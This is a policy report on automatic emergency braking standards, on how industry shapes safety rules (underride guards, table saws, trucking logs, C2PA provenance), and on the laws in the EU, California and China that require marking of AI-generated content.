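Swerving around an obstacle takes very roughly a second. At 25 mph, the software can therefore wait to brake until the driver has almost no chance of avoiding the crash. At 62 mph, it has to brake while an alert driver could still steer around the obstacle, and it has to identify the obstacle from six times as far away. Braking earlier prevents more crashes but also causes more false positives, where the car brakes when there is no danger. Better sensors reduce both crashes and false positives, but with any given sensor, a manufacturer can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

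### Ten miles an hour, or no contact at all

In 2016, NHTSA and IIHS brokered a voluntary commitment on automatic emergency braking by 20 manufacturers, which together had more than 99 percent of the American market. Under the terms given in IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 12 mph to 2 mph in the first test and did not slow down in the second would have passed.

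The federal standard, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. NHTSA set it out in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Top test speed, vehicle ahead | 25 mph | 62 mph |
| Result required | Lose 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact, in daylight and darkness |
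| Vehicles covered | 95 percent of those up to 10,000 pounds | All those up to 10,000 pounds |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for all | September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to 2031 |

The difference in speed matters more than it may appear to, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed:

(62 / 25)² ≈ 6

A car at 62 mph has about six times the energy of the same car at 25 mph. The commitment also did not require a full stop. Energy is proportional to speed squared, so slowing from 25 mph to 15 removes about a tenth as much as stopping from 62 mph (25² − 15² = 400, compared with 62² = 3,844). However, the driver may do some of that braking. In the version of the standard that NHTSA proposed in 2023, the 62 mph limit was for tests in which the driver also brakes, and the limit with no driver braking was 50 mph.

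NHTSA wanted the higher speeds because the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, where the commitment required nothing. It wanted the tests in darkness because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and crashes of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians.

### Half the crashes

The evidence that AEB prevents crashes is strong. IIHS estimated in 2020 that it cut front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes Studies Say* reports that IIHS found a 43 percent lower rate of rear-end crashes for pickups with AEB, based on police reports from 25 states for 2017 to 2020.

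The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Nine manufacturers supplied each vehicle's equipment list, and analysts matched the lists to police reports from 16 states, identifying 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed.

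Nobody knew how far each car had been driven, so the analysts used a substitute. AEB should prevent a car from hitting the one in front, but it shouldn't change how often someone else hits the car from behind. The number of times cars were struck therefore indicates how much they were on the road:

odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

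If cars without AEB struck others as often as they were struck, and cars with AEB struck others half as often as they were struck, the odds ratio would be 0.5 and the effectiveness 50 percent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle.

| Crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
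| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Front-to-rear, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| With pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| The same, fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

The last two rows are for cars whose AEB also detects pedestrians. The smaller reduction in the worst front-to-rear crashes may reflect very high speeds and drunk drivers, which these systems were not built to handle. The data included too few deaths to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone.

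AEB has also improved, cutting front-to-rear crashes by 51.6 percent in model years 2021 to 2023, up from 45.5 percent in 2015 to 2017. It works less well in the dark, in bad weather and on curves. A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examined nearly half a million front-to-rear crashes and found that cars with AEB turned up more often than expected in those involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces, though it did not measure effectiveness directly.

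The odds ratio would overstate AEB's benefit if careful people were more likely to buy it, because careful drivers hit fewer cars but get hit about as often as anyone else. But the measured effect did not shrink as AEB went from optional to standard, when selection by buyers should have mattered less. The estimates for newer models do depend on an adjustment, because so few new cars lacked AEB. Selection probably explains some of the 49 percent, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

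The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller, and it differs from the 2022 IIHS estimate that pedestrian AEB cut these crashes by 25 to 27 percent. The two figures measure slightly different things, since PARTS included cyclists and people on scooters and counted only crashes with a reported injury. Even so, the benefit to people outside the car is clearly smaller than the benefit in front-to-rear crashes.

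### Braking for nothing

The evidence on false braking is much thinner. The Drive, a motoring site, has reported that hundreds of Nissan Rogue owners said their cars braked dangerously for no reason, and that a judge let a class action over Nissan's system proceed. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how common it is. In November 2026, NHTSA asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that the agency doesn't have good figures either.

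Even a very accurate system may brake falsely more often than it prevents a crash, because crashes are rare. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and had nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019, or about one for every 1.5 million miles. A system that braked falsely once every 100,000 miles, or once every seven or eight years for a typical driver, would still do so about 15 times for every rear-end crash that would have happened without it.

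Most of those stops would do no harm, but on a busy highway a sudden stop can cause the car behind to crash into the one with AEB. This would also distort the PARTS results, because the method assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often a car is struck. If AEB really cut striking crashes by 40 percent but caused 20 percent more struck crashes, the method would report:

1 − (0.60 / 1.20) = 50%

NHTSA's *PARTS* describes a study that helps check for this, because it used the actual mileage of individual vehicles and so did not need to count crashes in which they were struck. It found a 50 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 48 percent from the usual method. If false braking were causing many crashes, the usual method should have given the higher figure. This is reassuring about AEB on average, but the average could hide one manufacturer's bad system. PARTS publishes only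 combined results, so outsiders can't tell whose system is worst.

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel trench cover, which can falsely register on radar as an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. The car fails if AEB adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about a third of the braking in a hard stop.

These tests cover two known causes of false braking, but a car could pass both and still brake needlessly for overpasses, shadows, plastic bags or cars parked along a bend. The standard tests much more thoroughly for missed dangers, using several scenarios and a range of speeds. A manufacturer unsure of passing those tests therefore has a reason to make the system more sensitive. The two false-braking tests would do little to prevent this, though angry customers and recalls might do more.

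NHTSA considered two alternatives to the two track tests but kept the tests. It could have required manufacturers to document how they guard against false braking (a process standard) or to store data from the car about when AEB activates. Stored data would eventually have helped answer the question NHTSA put to the public in 2026.

The standard also bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may deactivate itself in certain situations. This prevents drivers from turning AEB off permanently after it startles them once. But drivers whose cars often brake for no reason have no remedy except going to the dealer. Frequent false braking could turn people against AEB, as they turned against the seatbelt interlock.

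### A deadline that moved

Congress ordered the automatic emergency braking standard in the November 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA proposed it in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments, and issued the final rule in May 2024. The agency forecast that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

Toyota, Volkswagen, the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. Petitioners asked for permission to install an off switch, for tests that allowed contact at up to 6.2 mph, and for more than one attempt at each test, such as needing to pass only five runs out of seven.

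The request for several attempts was their best argument. Sensors and brakes vary a little from run to run, and NHTSA set no limit on how many tests it could run on a car. If a car avoids contact 99 percent of the time, its chance of getting through 30 runs without touching anything is:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

An automatic emergency braking system would need to succeed 99.8 percent of the time on each run to have a 95 percent chance of passing every run. Manufacturers can get that extra reliability by making the system brake earlier, but this is the change most likely to cause false positives. On the other hand, the system has only one attempt to avoid hitting a pedestrian in the road.

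The case for allowing slight contact was more mixed. A car that slows from 62 mph to 6.2 mph has lost 99 percent of its kinetic energy, so its passengers would hardly be worse off than if it had stopped. But for the same reason, the allowance would shorten the braking distance by only 1 percent. The allowance would mostly help at low speeds, where the car could still knock over a pedestrian.

In November 2024, NHTSA rejected these three requests and made only small changes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's account of the dispute, quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, calling this "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules and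 consider postponing them. In February, the court put the case on hold at the government's request. In March 2026, the government told the court that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years, and as of April the case had not progressed.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. According to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, early tests of 2025 models showed that AEB still has trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

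Safety groups, including the National Consumers League (2026), objected to the delay the same day. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, noting that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also found the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the launch of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

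The 90 percent figure is weak evidence that manufacturers can meet the 2029 deadline, because a car can have "some form of AEB" and still fall far short of the federal standard. NHTSA's evidence for a delay is also weaker than it looks. Manufacturers had largely designed their 2025 models before the final rule came out, so the tests show little about what they could build by 2029. In 2024, the agency considered similar shortcomings and concluded that five years was enough.

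The uncertainty may itself have slowed progress. A rule that forces manufacturers to improve their technology works only if they expect to have to meet it, and since January 2025 they have had good reason to doubt that they will. There is no direct evidence that any of them held back, but spending heavily to meet a standard the government is reconsidering would be a questionable business decision.

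NHTSA forecasts that the rule will save 362 lives a year once every car complies. If so, exempting two model years would mean roughly 700 more deaths over the life of those cars. The true number is probably lower, because AEB is improving anyway and some cars will meet the standard early. It would be lower still if systems rushed out for 2029 caused crashes by braking when there was no hazard, but NHTSA has not published an estimate of that risk.

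### What the weak promise achieved

On 2 December 2026, eight days after NHTSA proposed the delay, IIHS announced that manufacturers had met the last goal of the 2016 commitment. Stellantis was the last to finish, when it put AEB in all its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, a class of heavy pickups and vans. The commitment required less than this, because its 95 percent target applied to all of a manufacturer's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds together. A company that mostly sold cars could have met it while leaving many of its heavy pickups without AEB.

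The commitment's main advantage was speed. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, two years before the federal rule was issued and at least seven before manufacturers must comply with it. Every car in the PARTS studies predates the rule, so the 49 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes came from systems that no federal standard required. The commitment wasn't responsible for all of that reduction, since some manufacturers would have installed AEB anyway, as they did with rear cameras, and safety ratings also rewarded it. But it probably brought AEB to cheaper models sooner.

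The low requirement also did less harm than one might expect. Manufacturers could have met it with systems that took only 10 mph off a slow crash, but many current systems do far better, and IIHS has since added tests at higher speeds and with pedestrians at night. The easy target may even have helped, because systems that only had to brake late and at low speed could be installed widely without many false alarms, then improved with experience.

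The commitment did much less for pedestrians, whom its terms did not mention. Pedestrians have no say in which cars people buy, and buyers have less reason to pay for pedestrians' protection than for their own. A binding standard could add the most here, but the technology is also at its weakest, since most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when it works less well. A modest pedestrian requirement in 2016, tightened every few years, might have been a better plan than having no requirement at first and later requiring cars to avoid all contact.

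## Who writes the specification, and who gains from it?

Capture of a specification means shaping a technical rule to suit the firms it governs or the vendors who supply the required technology. Most industries try to influence the rules that bind them. Carmakers, for example, negotiated the terms of the 2016 commitment on automatic braking, and their trade association later sued over the stricter federal standard.

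Influence on a safety rule is often easy to prove, because lobbying leaves letters, petitions and lawsuits behind. Proving that the influence did harm is harder, because it requires showing that a better rule was available and would have worked. Lobbying clearly influenced American rules on trailer guards, table saws and truckers' logs, but the evidence that it did harm is patchy. AI standards are too new to have a record of harm, though large AI companies hold many of the seats on the committees that write them.

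### Guards that most trailers already had

A car that runs into the back of a semitrailer can slide underneath, so that the edge of the trailer comes through the windscreen. A rear guard, a steel bar hanging below the trailer, is supposed to stop the car. In the 1960s, federal rules let the bar hang 30 inches above the road and set no minimum strength for it.

When the Department of Transportation proposed a stronger guard in 1969, the American Trucking Associations (ATA) objected to the cost. The trailer makers' association thought it "far more practical" to make Volkswagen and others build bigger cars, according to documents obtained by ProPublica and the television programme Frontline. The department gave up. NHTSA tried again in January 1981 with a guard that it expected to cost $50 and the industry expected to cost $127, but dropped the idea under the Reagan administration. A strength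 requirement took effect in 1998.

IIHS later drove Chevrolet Malibus into trailers from the eight largest manufacturers at 35 mph. Many guards built to a stronger Canadian standard held when the full width or half the width of the car hit the trailer. Only Manac's guard also held when just 30 percent of the car's width hit the trailer. In that crash, the car hits the end of the bar, outside the supporting posts, and the bar bends.

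The new federal standard, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Impact Guards, Rear Impact Protection* (2022), adopted the Canadian requirements and left out the 30 percent test.

| Requirement at 35 mph | New trailers already meeting it | Extra lives saved a year | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and 50 percent overlap (the 2022 rule) | 94% | 0.56 | $9 million |
| Adding 30 percent overlap (rejected) | 28% | 0.75 to 1.5 | $103 million to $161 million |

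The rule mostly required what manufacturers were already selling. If the guards work equally well on every trailer, those on the 94 percent of trailers that already had them would save about nine lives a year, which can't be credited to the rule.

ProPublica's documents are strong evidence that the industry delayed a better truck underride guard before 1998. The delay probably led to deaths, but nobody can say how many, because NHTSA undercounted underride crashes for decades and the guards it finally required often failed too.

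The case that the industry captured the 2022 rule is weaker, because NHTSA had a reason of its own to reject the tougher test. It put the cost at $69 million or more per life saved, and the department values a life at $11.6 million for such decisions. But most of that cost is fuel, because NHTSA assumed that stronger guards would be heavier. Safety groups replied that one manufacturer, Stoughton, already sold a stronger guard that added neither weight nor cost. Taking the fuel out of NHTSA's lowest estimate changes the result:

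$9.9 million ÷ 1.5 lives ≈ $6.6 million per life

$9.9 million ÷ 0.75 lives ≈ $13.2 million per life

That range includes the department's threshold, so the decision depended heavily on how much a good guard has to weigh.

The safety groups also argued that the weak rule would increase demand for weak guards and so cause deaths. NHTSA answered in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Impact Guards; Rear Impact Protection* (2024) that the groups had given no evidence for this and that the new requirements were stricter than the old ones. NHTSA was right that the groups had not proved harm, but a low standard can still waste a chance to set a better one.

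### A safety standard and a hundred patents

Table saws are the clearest case in which a rule could have enriched a patent holder. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds of touching skin, leaving a small cut instead of a severed finger. Robert Adler, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), recounts in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S Adler* that Gass tried for several years to license the brake to saw makers, without success. Gass and two colleagues then began making their own saws under the name SawStop.

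In 2003, Gass and others connected with SawStop petitioned the CPSC to require such protection on every table saw. The agency eventually proposed a performance standard that limits the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second. The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that Americans suffer about 49,000 medically treated blade injuries a year, about 9 percent of them amputations. It also estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

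The proposed standard didn't specify how a saw should detect a finger, so any design that kept the cut shallow enough could pass. But SawStop's patents limited the alternatives. Bosch had sold a competing saw until January 2017, when a trade tribunal found that it infringed two SawStop patents and banned its import. The only other alternative the CPSC knew of was Felder's, on a saw that cost more than $25,000. The agency expected a mandate to encourage new inventions and offered manufacturers three years to comply.

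In February 2024, SawStop, which had more than 100 patents, offered to give up an important one once a rule took effect. That May, it sued Felder over three others. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak, who opposed the rule, concluded in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper". Small manufacturers were at even greater risk than Bosch. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, predicted in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all of these manufacturers would leave the market.

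The saw makers defended their own specification, a voluntary industry standard that has required a better blade guard since 2010. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that the law obliges the CPSC to rely on such a standard if it works. The evidence on whether this one works is mixed. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times as high on saws without the new guard. But the number of injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2021, even as the guards spread, and the CPSC suspected that more careful people had bought the newer saws.

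The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In a statement about this and other withdrawals, it listed reduced competition among its objections to such rules.

SawStop's influence on the proposal was open, since its own people wrote the petition. But no buyer ever paid a monopoly price because of the rule, so that harm remained a forecast. A rule can also enrich one firm and still be worth having. The CPSC valued the protection at $3,153 over the life of a small bench saw. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900, compared with $129 for the cheapest ordinary one, so the benefits could have outweighed the extra cost even at SawStop's price. However, pain and suffering make up about two-thirds of the injury costs behind that valuation, and SawStop might have charged more once the law required its technology.

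### The big fleets and the log

The electronic logging mandate divided the trucking industry by company size. The Trucking Alliance, a group of large carriers that included J.B. Hunt and Maverick, lobbied for the mandate, and the American Trucking Associations supported it. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association fought it in court, winning the 2011 case that overturned the first rule but losing its challenge to the second in 2016.

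Large carriers had little to lose because many already used electronic recorders, and the final rule let any carrier that had installed an older type before the deadline keep it until December 2019. An owner-operator with a paper logbook had to buy a new device straight away. Large carriers could also spread the cost of training and software over thousands of trucks, and had ways to avoid the warehouse delays that use up a driver's legal hours.

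This is good evidence that large carriers wanted the rule and that parts of it suited them. It doesn't show that they caused the rule, because IIHS had been asking for automatic recorders since the 1980s. Some of the burden on small carriers was also legitimate. Before the mandate, inspectors caught owner-operators breaking the hours limits far more often than they caught large carriers' drivers doing so. Carriers that followed the limits could fairly complain about rivals who won loads by exceeding them.

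OOIDA has a better case on safety. Small carriers bore most of the disruption, and their crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms. The freight boom of 2018 makes it harder to tell whether the mandate drove any of them out of business. OOIDA's objection was probably never just a defence of cheating, since Guthrie reports that the group joined the ATA in November 2026 in backing the removal of suspect devices.

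### Regulators need the industry's engineers

Regulators often can't write a workable rule without the industry's engineers, and this is the usual defence of industry influence. NHTSA needed to know how a guard's posts attach to a trailer's frame, and FMCSA needed evidence from carriers that had used electronic recorders for years, though nearly all of those carriers were large.

The people who know the most also have the most at stake. When the CPSC estimated the cost of redesigning table saws, the makers' trade association gave it a figure of $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer. Gass told the agency that tooling had cost SawStop about $200,000 for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. The figures don't cover exactly the same work, but each favored the side that supplied it.

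Expert advice from an interested company is most useful when others can check it. Wabash, a trailer manufacturer, agreed with NHTSA that Manac's guard gave up some protection in full-width crashes to do better in the 30 percent test. Wabash competes with Manac, which is a reason for suspicion, but IIHS's measurements supported its point. In the full-width test, the Malibu slid 1,350 millimetres under Manac's trailer and 990 under Wabash's. The measurements did not support a general argument against the tougher test, because other guards passed all three tests without that weakness.

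### Who writes the standard for AI provenance?

The leading specification for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-authentication company Truepic founded it in 2021 as a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Its steering committee has since included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony. Other members can join the groups that draft the text. The human rights organisation WITNESS helped lead the coalition's work on possible harms.

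The companies on that committee make AI generators, cameras and editing software, and run some of the platforms that would display the records. Their expertise is useful because a camera's records are worthless if platforms can't read them. But some of these companies also have duties under the new laws, so they are helping to decide what the specification requires of them. Besides writing the specification, C2PA keeps a list of the certificate issuers that software should trust. A small camera maker that can't afford to qualify could have its genuine photographs marked as coming from an unknown source, though this harm is a possibility and has not been documented.

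California's law relies on a specification like C2PA's without naming one. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip such data from users' uploads. The rules for camera and phone makers refer to those specifications in a similar way and cover devices first produced from 2028.

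The wording lets engineers improve the specification without waiting for the legislature. It also favours whoever is already established, because platforms don't have to read a new format until many others have adopted it, and few will adopt a format that platforms don't read. It is arguable whether an industry coalition is an "established standards-setting body", but C2PA has been taking its specification through the International Organization for Standardization, and approval there would largely settle the question.

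The bill became easier on companies as it went through the legislature. An earlier version would have required platforms to label machine-readable provenance data they detected in any format, and would have banned tools designed mainly to remove the hidden marks. The final version limited the labeling duty to common formats and dropped the ban. The bill's text doesn't show who asked for these changes. The first change is sensible, because no platform can read every format. The second is harder to justify on those grounds, though the ban might also have applied to researchers who test how robust the marks are.

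### The European code and the standards committees

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content but gives few details on how to do so, which a voluntary code of practice is meant to supply. Independent experts drafted the code, and hundreds of participants and observers from industry, universities and civil society commented through a survey, meetings and workshops. Member states and members of the European Parliament also contributed, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

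The second draft, published on 5 March 2026, was shorter and more flexible than the first. Providers would combine secured metadata with a watermark. The drafters made logging optional, along with fingerprinting, which stores a compact description of each output so that someone can recognise a copy later. They also removed a classification that separated AI-generated content from content that AI had only helped to make. Companies that label deepfakes could design their own labels within some common rules and choose whether to support a future EU icon.

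The Commission describes the new draft as "reducing the compliance burden", which is what companies usually ask for. But proving that companies influenced the draft would require matching the changes to particular comments, and civil society groups may have wanted some of the changes too, since a log of everything that people generate is a privacy risk as well as an expense. A fingerprint or log could identify an image after someone has stripped its metadata and damaged its watermark, so making both optional removes a backup. The harm from this is also uncertain, because it depends on how often metadata and watermarks fail.

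Standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come from a different process. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing so. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements, so most will probably follow the standard.

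Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, criticised this arrangement in *Bias Baked In* (2025). Of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The group argued that the AI Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights, and that engineers from large technology companies have neither the expertise nor the democratic authority to decide what those rights require.

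CEN and CENELEC generally answer such criticism by saying that national standards bodies, not companies, vote on European standards. These bodies vote after their experts have looked for consensus, and EU law requires the process to encourage participation by small businesses, consumers and trade unions. This answer is only partly convincing, because a multinational can have employees in several national delegations and pay them to attend meetings for years. A consumer group may have one overworked expert, and the European organisations that represent consumers and unions can comment on a draft but can't vote it down.

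A headcount doesn't show who won the arguments, or that the standards will be bad. Many of the company experts may want a demanding standard, particularly if their employers already meet it. Such a standard would help safety but could raise costs for smaller rivals, as electronic logs did for small carriers.

### What has worked against capture

Independent testing has the best record. After IIHS published its crash tests, several large manufacturers strengthened their guards without any new rule. In 2017, IIHS created the Toughguard award for trailers that pass all three tests. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that by 2022 nine manufacturers, including the eight largest, had earned it on some or all of their trailers. But NHTSA estimated that only 28 percent of new trailers that needed a guard had one that could pass the 30 percent test. Insurers fund IIHS and save money when crashes do less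 damage, so it has interests too, but they are closer to the public's than a trailer maker's are.

A tester also needs to examine the finished product. The federal rule lets manufacturers test a guard on a rigid frame instead of a trailer. IIHS's *New federal rule on truck underride protection does not go far enough* (2022) called for crash tests of guards mounted on trailers. NHTSA replied that its data showed similar results either way, and that trailer tests would force small manufacturers to destroy a large share of their output. In June 2026, Wabash recalled more than 900 trailers because of improperly installed guards (Lockridge, 2026, *Wabash Trailers Recalled for Improperly Installed Underride Guards*), a mistake that a test on a rigid frame can't catch.

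Publishing the results lets outsiders check the regulator as well as the industry. The transport department, for example, researched side guards, which protect pedestrians and cyclists from going under a truck. Quon Kwan, the official who supervised the project, told PBS Frontline and ProPublica that he regretted watering down the researchers' report. The department answered that it lacked the data to recommend requiring the guards. If it had published the researchers' original draft alongside its objections, readers could have judged for themselves.

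Rules based on current products become outdated as products improve. Review dates can help, but only if the agency has time to do the reviews. Congress told NHTSA to reconsider the rear-guard standard within five years, by mid-2027, but the agency has a poor record with deadlines. By 2022 it had finished only six of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, all six late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Its staff has since fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

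Giving the public seats on committees has had mixed results. Congress created a 16-member committee on underride crashes, and NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP22-004* (2024) lists two representatives of crash victims among the members, alongside truckers, engineers, insurers and police. One was Marianne Karth, whose two daughters died after their car went under a trailer. A slim majority recommended that NHTSA begin work on a possible side-guard mandate, while the ATA's representative joined a minority that wanted more research. Transport Topics' *Divided Final Report Issued on Side Underride Protection* quotes his complaint that the report "dismissed industry concerns". The seats put the victims' case on the official record, but the committee could only make recommendations.

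Patent commitments work best when a company makes them early and without conditions. Volvo patented the modern three-point seatbelt and let other carmakers use it for free, so belt mandates never depended on one supplier. SawStop's offer covered a single patent and applied only after a mandate took effect. The CPSC had no power to license SawStop's other patents or control prices, and its *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* noted that the record contained no promise to license them on fair and reasonable terms. C2PA is in a better position because it offers its specification royalty-free. But a promise from C2PA's members can't bind a company that never joined, so a legislature that relies on the specification should find out who else holds relevant patents before the mandate takes effect.

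## Which AI safeguards do governments already require?

The EU, California and China require AI companies to mark the images, sound and video their systems generate. Fewer laws require AI systems to refuse requests, and those laws are narrower. California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent.

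The European and Californian laws leave testing mostly to the companies, and none of them sets a figure that a safeguard must reach. These are the main duties, apart from those on logging:

| Law and start date | Who must do what | Type of standard | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking rule, August 2026 | AI providers mark output and make it detectable | Performance in the law, mostly design in the code | Company's own tests; authorities can investigate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
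| EU ban on intimate images, December 2026 | AI providers prevent sexual images made without consent, and child abuse material | Performance | Authorities can investigate | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California AI Transparency Act, August 2026 | AI providers add a hidden disclosure and offer a tool to read it | Design | Lawsuit by a public lawyer | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California AB 853, 2027 and 2028 | Platforms, model-hosting sites and camera makers support the disclosures | Design | The same | The same |
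| China's labelling measures, September 2025 | AI providers add labels; platforms look for them | Design | Registration and app-store review | Set by other laws |
| California companion chatbot law, January 2026 | Operators keep a suicide and self-harm protocol | Mostly process | Published protocol; lawsuit by an injured person | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

### Europe's marking rule

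Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, to ensure that the system's output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

Article 50 is a performance standard, but unlike the American rule on automatic braking, it has no test. It sets no minimum for how many marked pictures a detector must still recognise after someone crops them.

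The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, specifies how to mark such content. A company that signs the code must generally use both digitally signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

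The code doesn't name a metadata product, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA's technology meets the code's description. So in practice most signatories face a design standard, though they may use another technique, even a single one, if they can prove that it works at least as well.

Signatories must also offer a free detector for their marks, though smaller companies may charge heavy users. Because text watermarks are less reliable, signatories may limit the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers. By 2 February 2027, they must make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that people can check a suspicious picture without trying every company's tool.

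Before release and regularly afterwards, signatories must test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. They must also test resistance to deliberate removal and forgery. But until recognised benchmarks exist, they use their own, and the code sets no maximum error rate. They have to show the authorities their documents only when asked. American carmakers also certify their own products, but against a published test that NHTSA can repeat.

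### What signing the code does

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the voluntary code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026, according to Reed Smith. Signatories can therefore rely on the code to show that they comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the code is not a safe harbour, because authorities can still investigate whether a signatory has done what it promised.

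A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has to justify its own methods. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that non-signatories may have to compare their measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the section on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The image-generation company Midjourney and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are not on the list, but Article 50 still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

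Separate guidelines explain which content needs a mark. Faegre Drinker reports that spellchecking, grammar correction and translation don't require one, while summaries and substantial rewrites do. Providers may also leave out the mark in closed industrial or business settings with safeguards against misuse.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the text of the transparency guidelines on 20 July, but said that they would apply only after formal adoption in every language. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were online in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. The delay probably made little practical difference, because the guidelines are not binding and, as William Fry (2026) points out, the EU's Court of Justice has the final word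 on what the Act means.

### Dates and fines in Europe

New systems had to comply with the marking rule from 2 August 2026, while those already on the market had until 2 December. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the later date as a last-minute compromise. The Commission and the member states had wanted February 2027, and the European Parliament November 2026. Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

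The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower.

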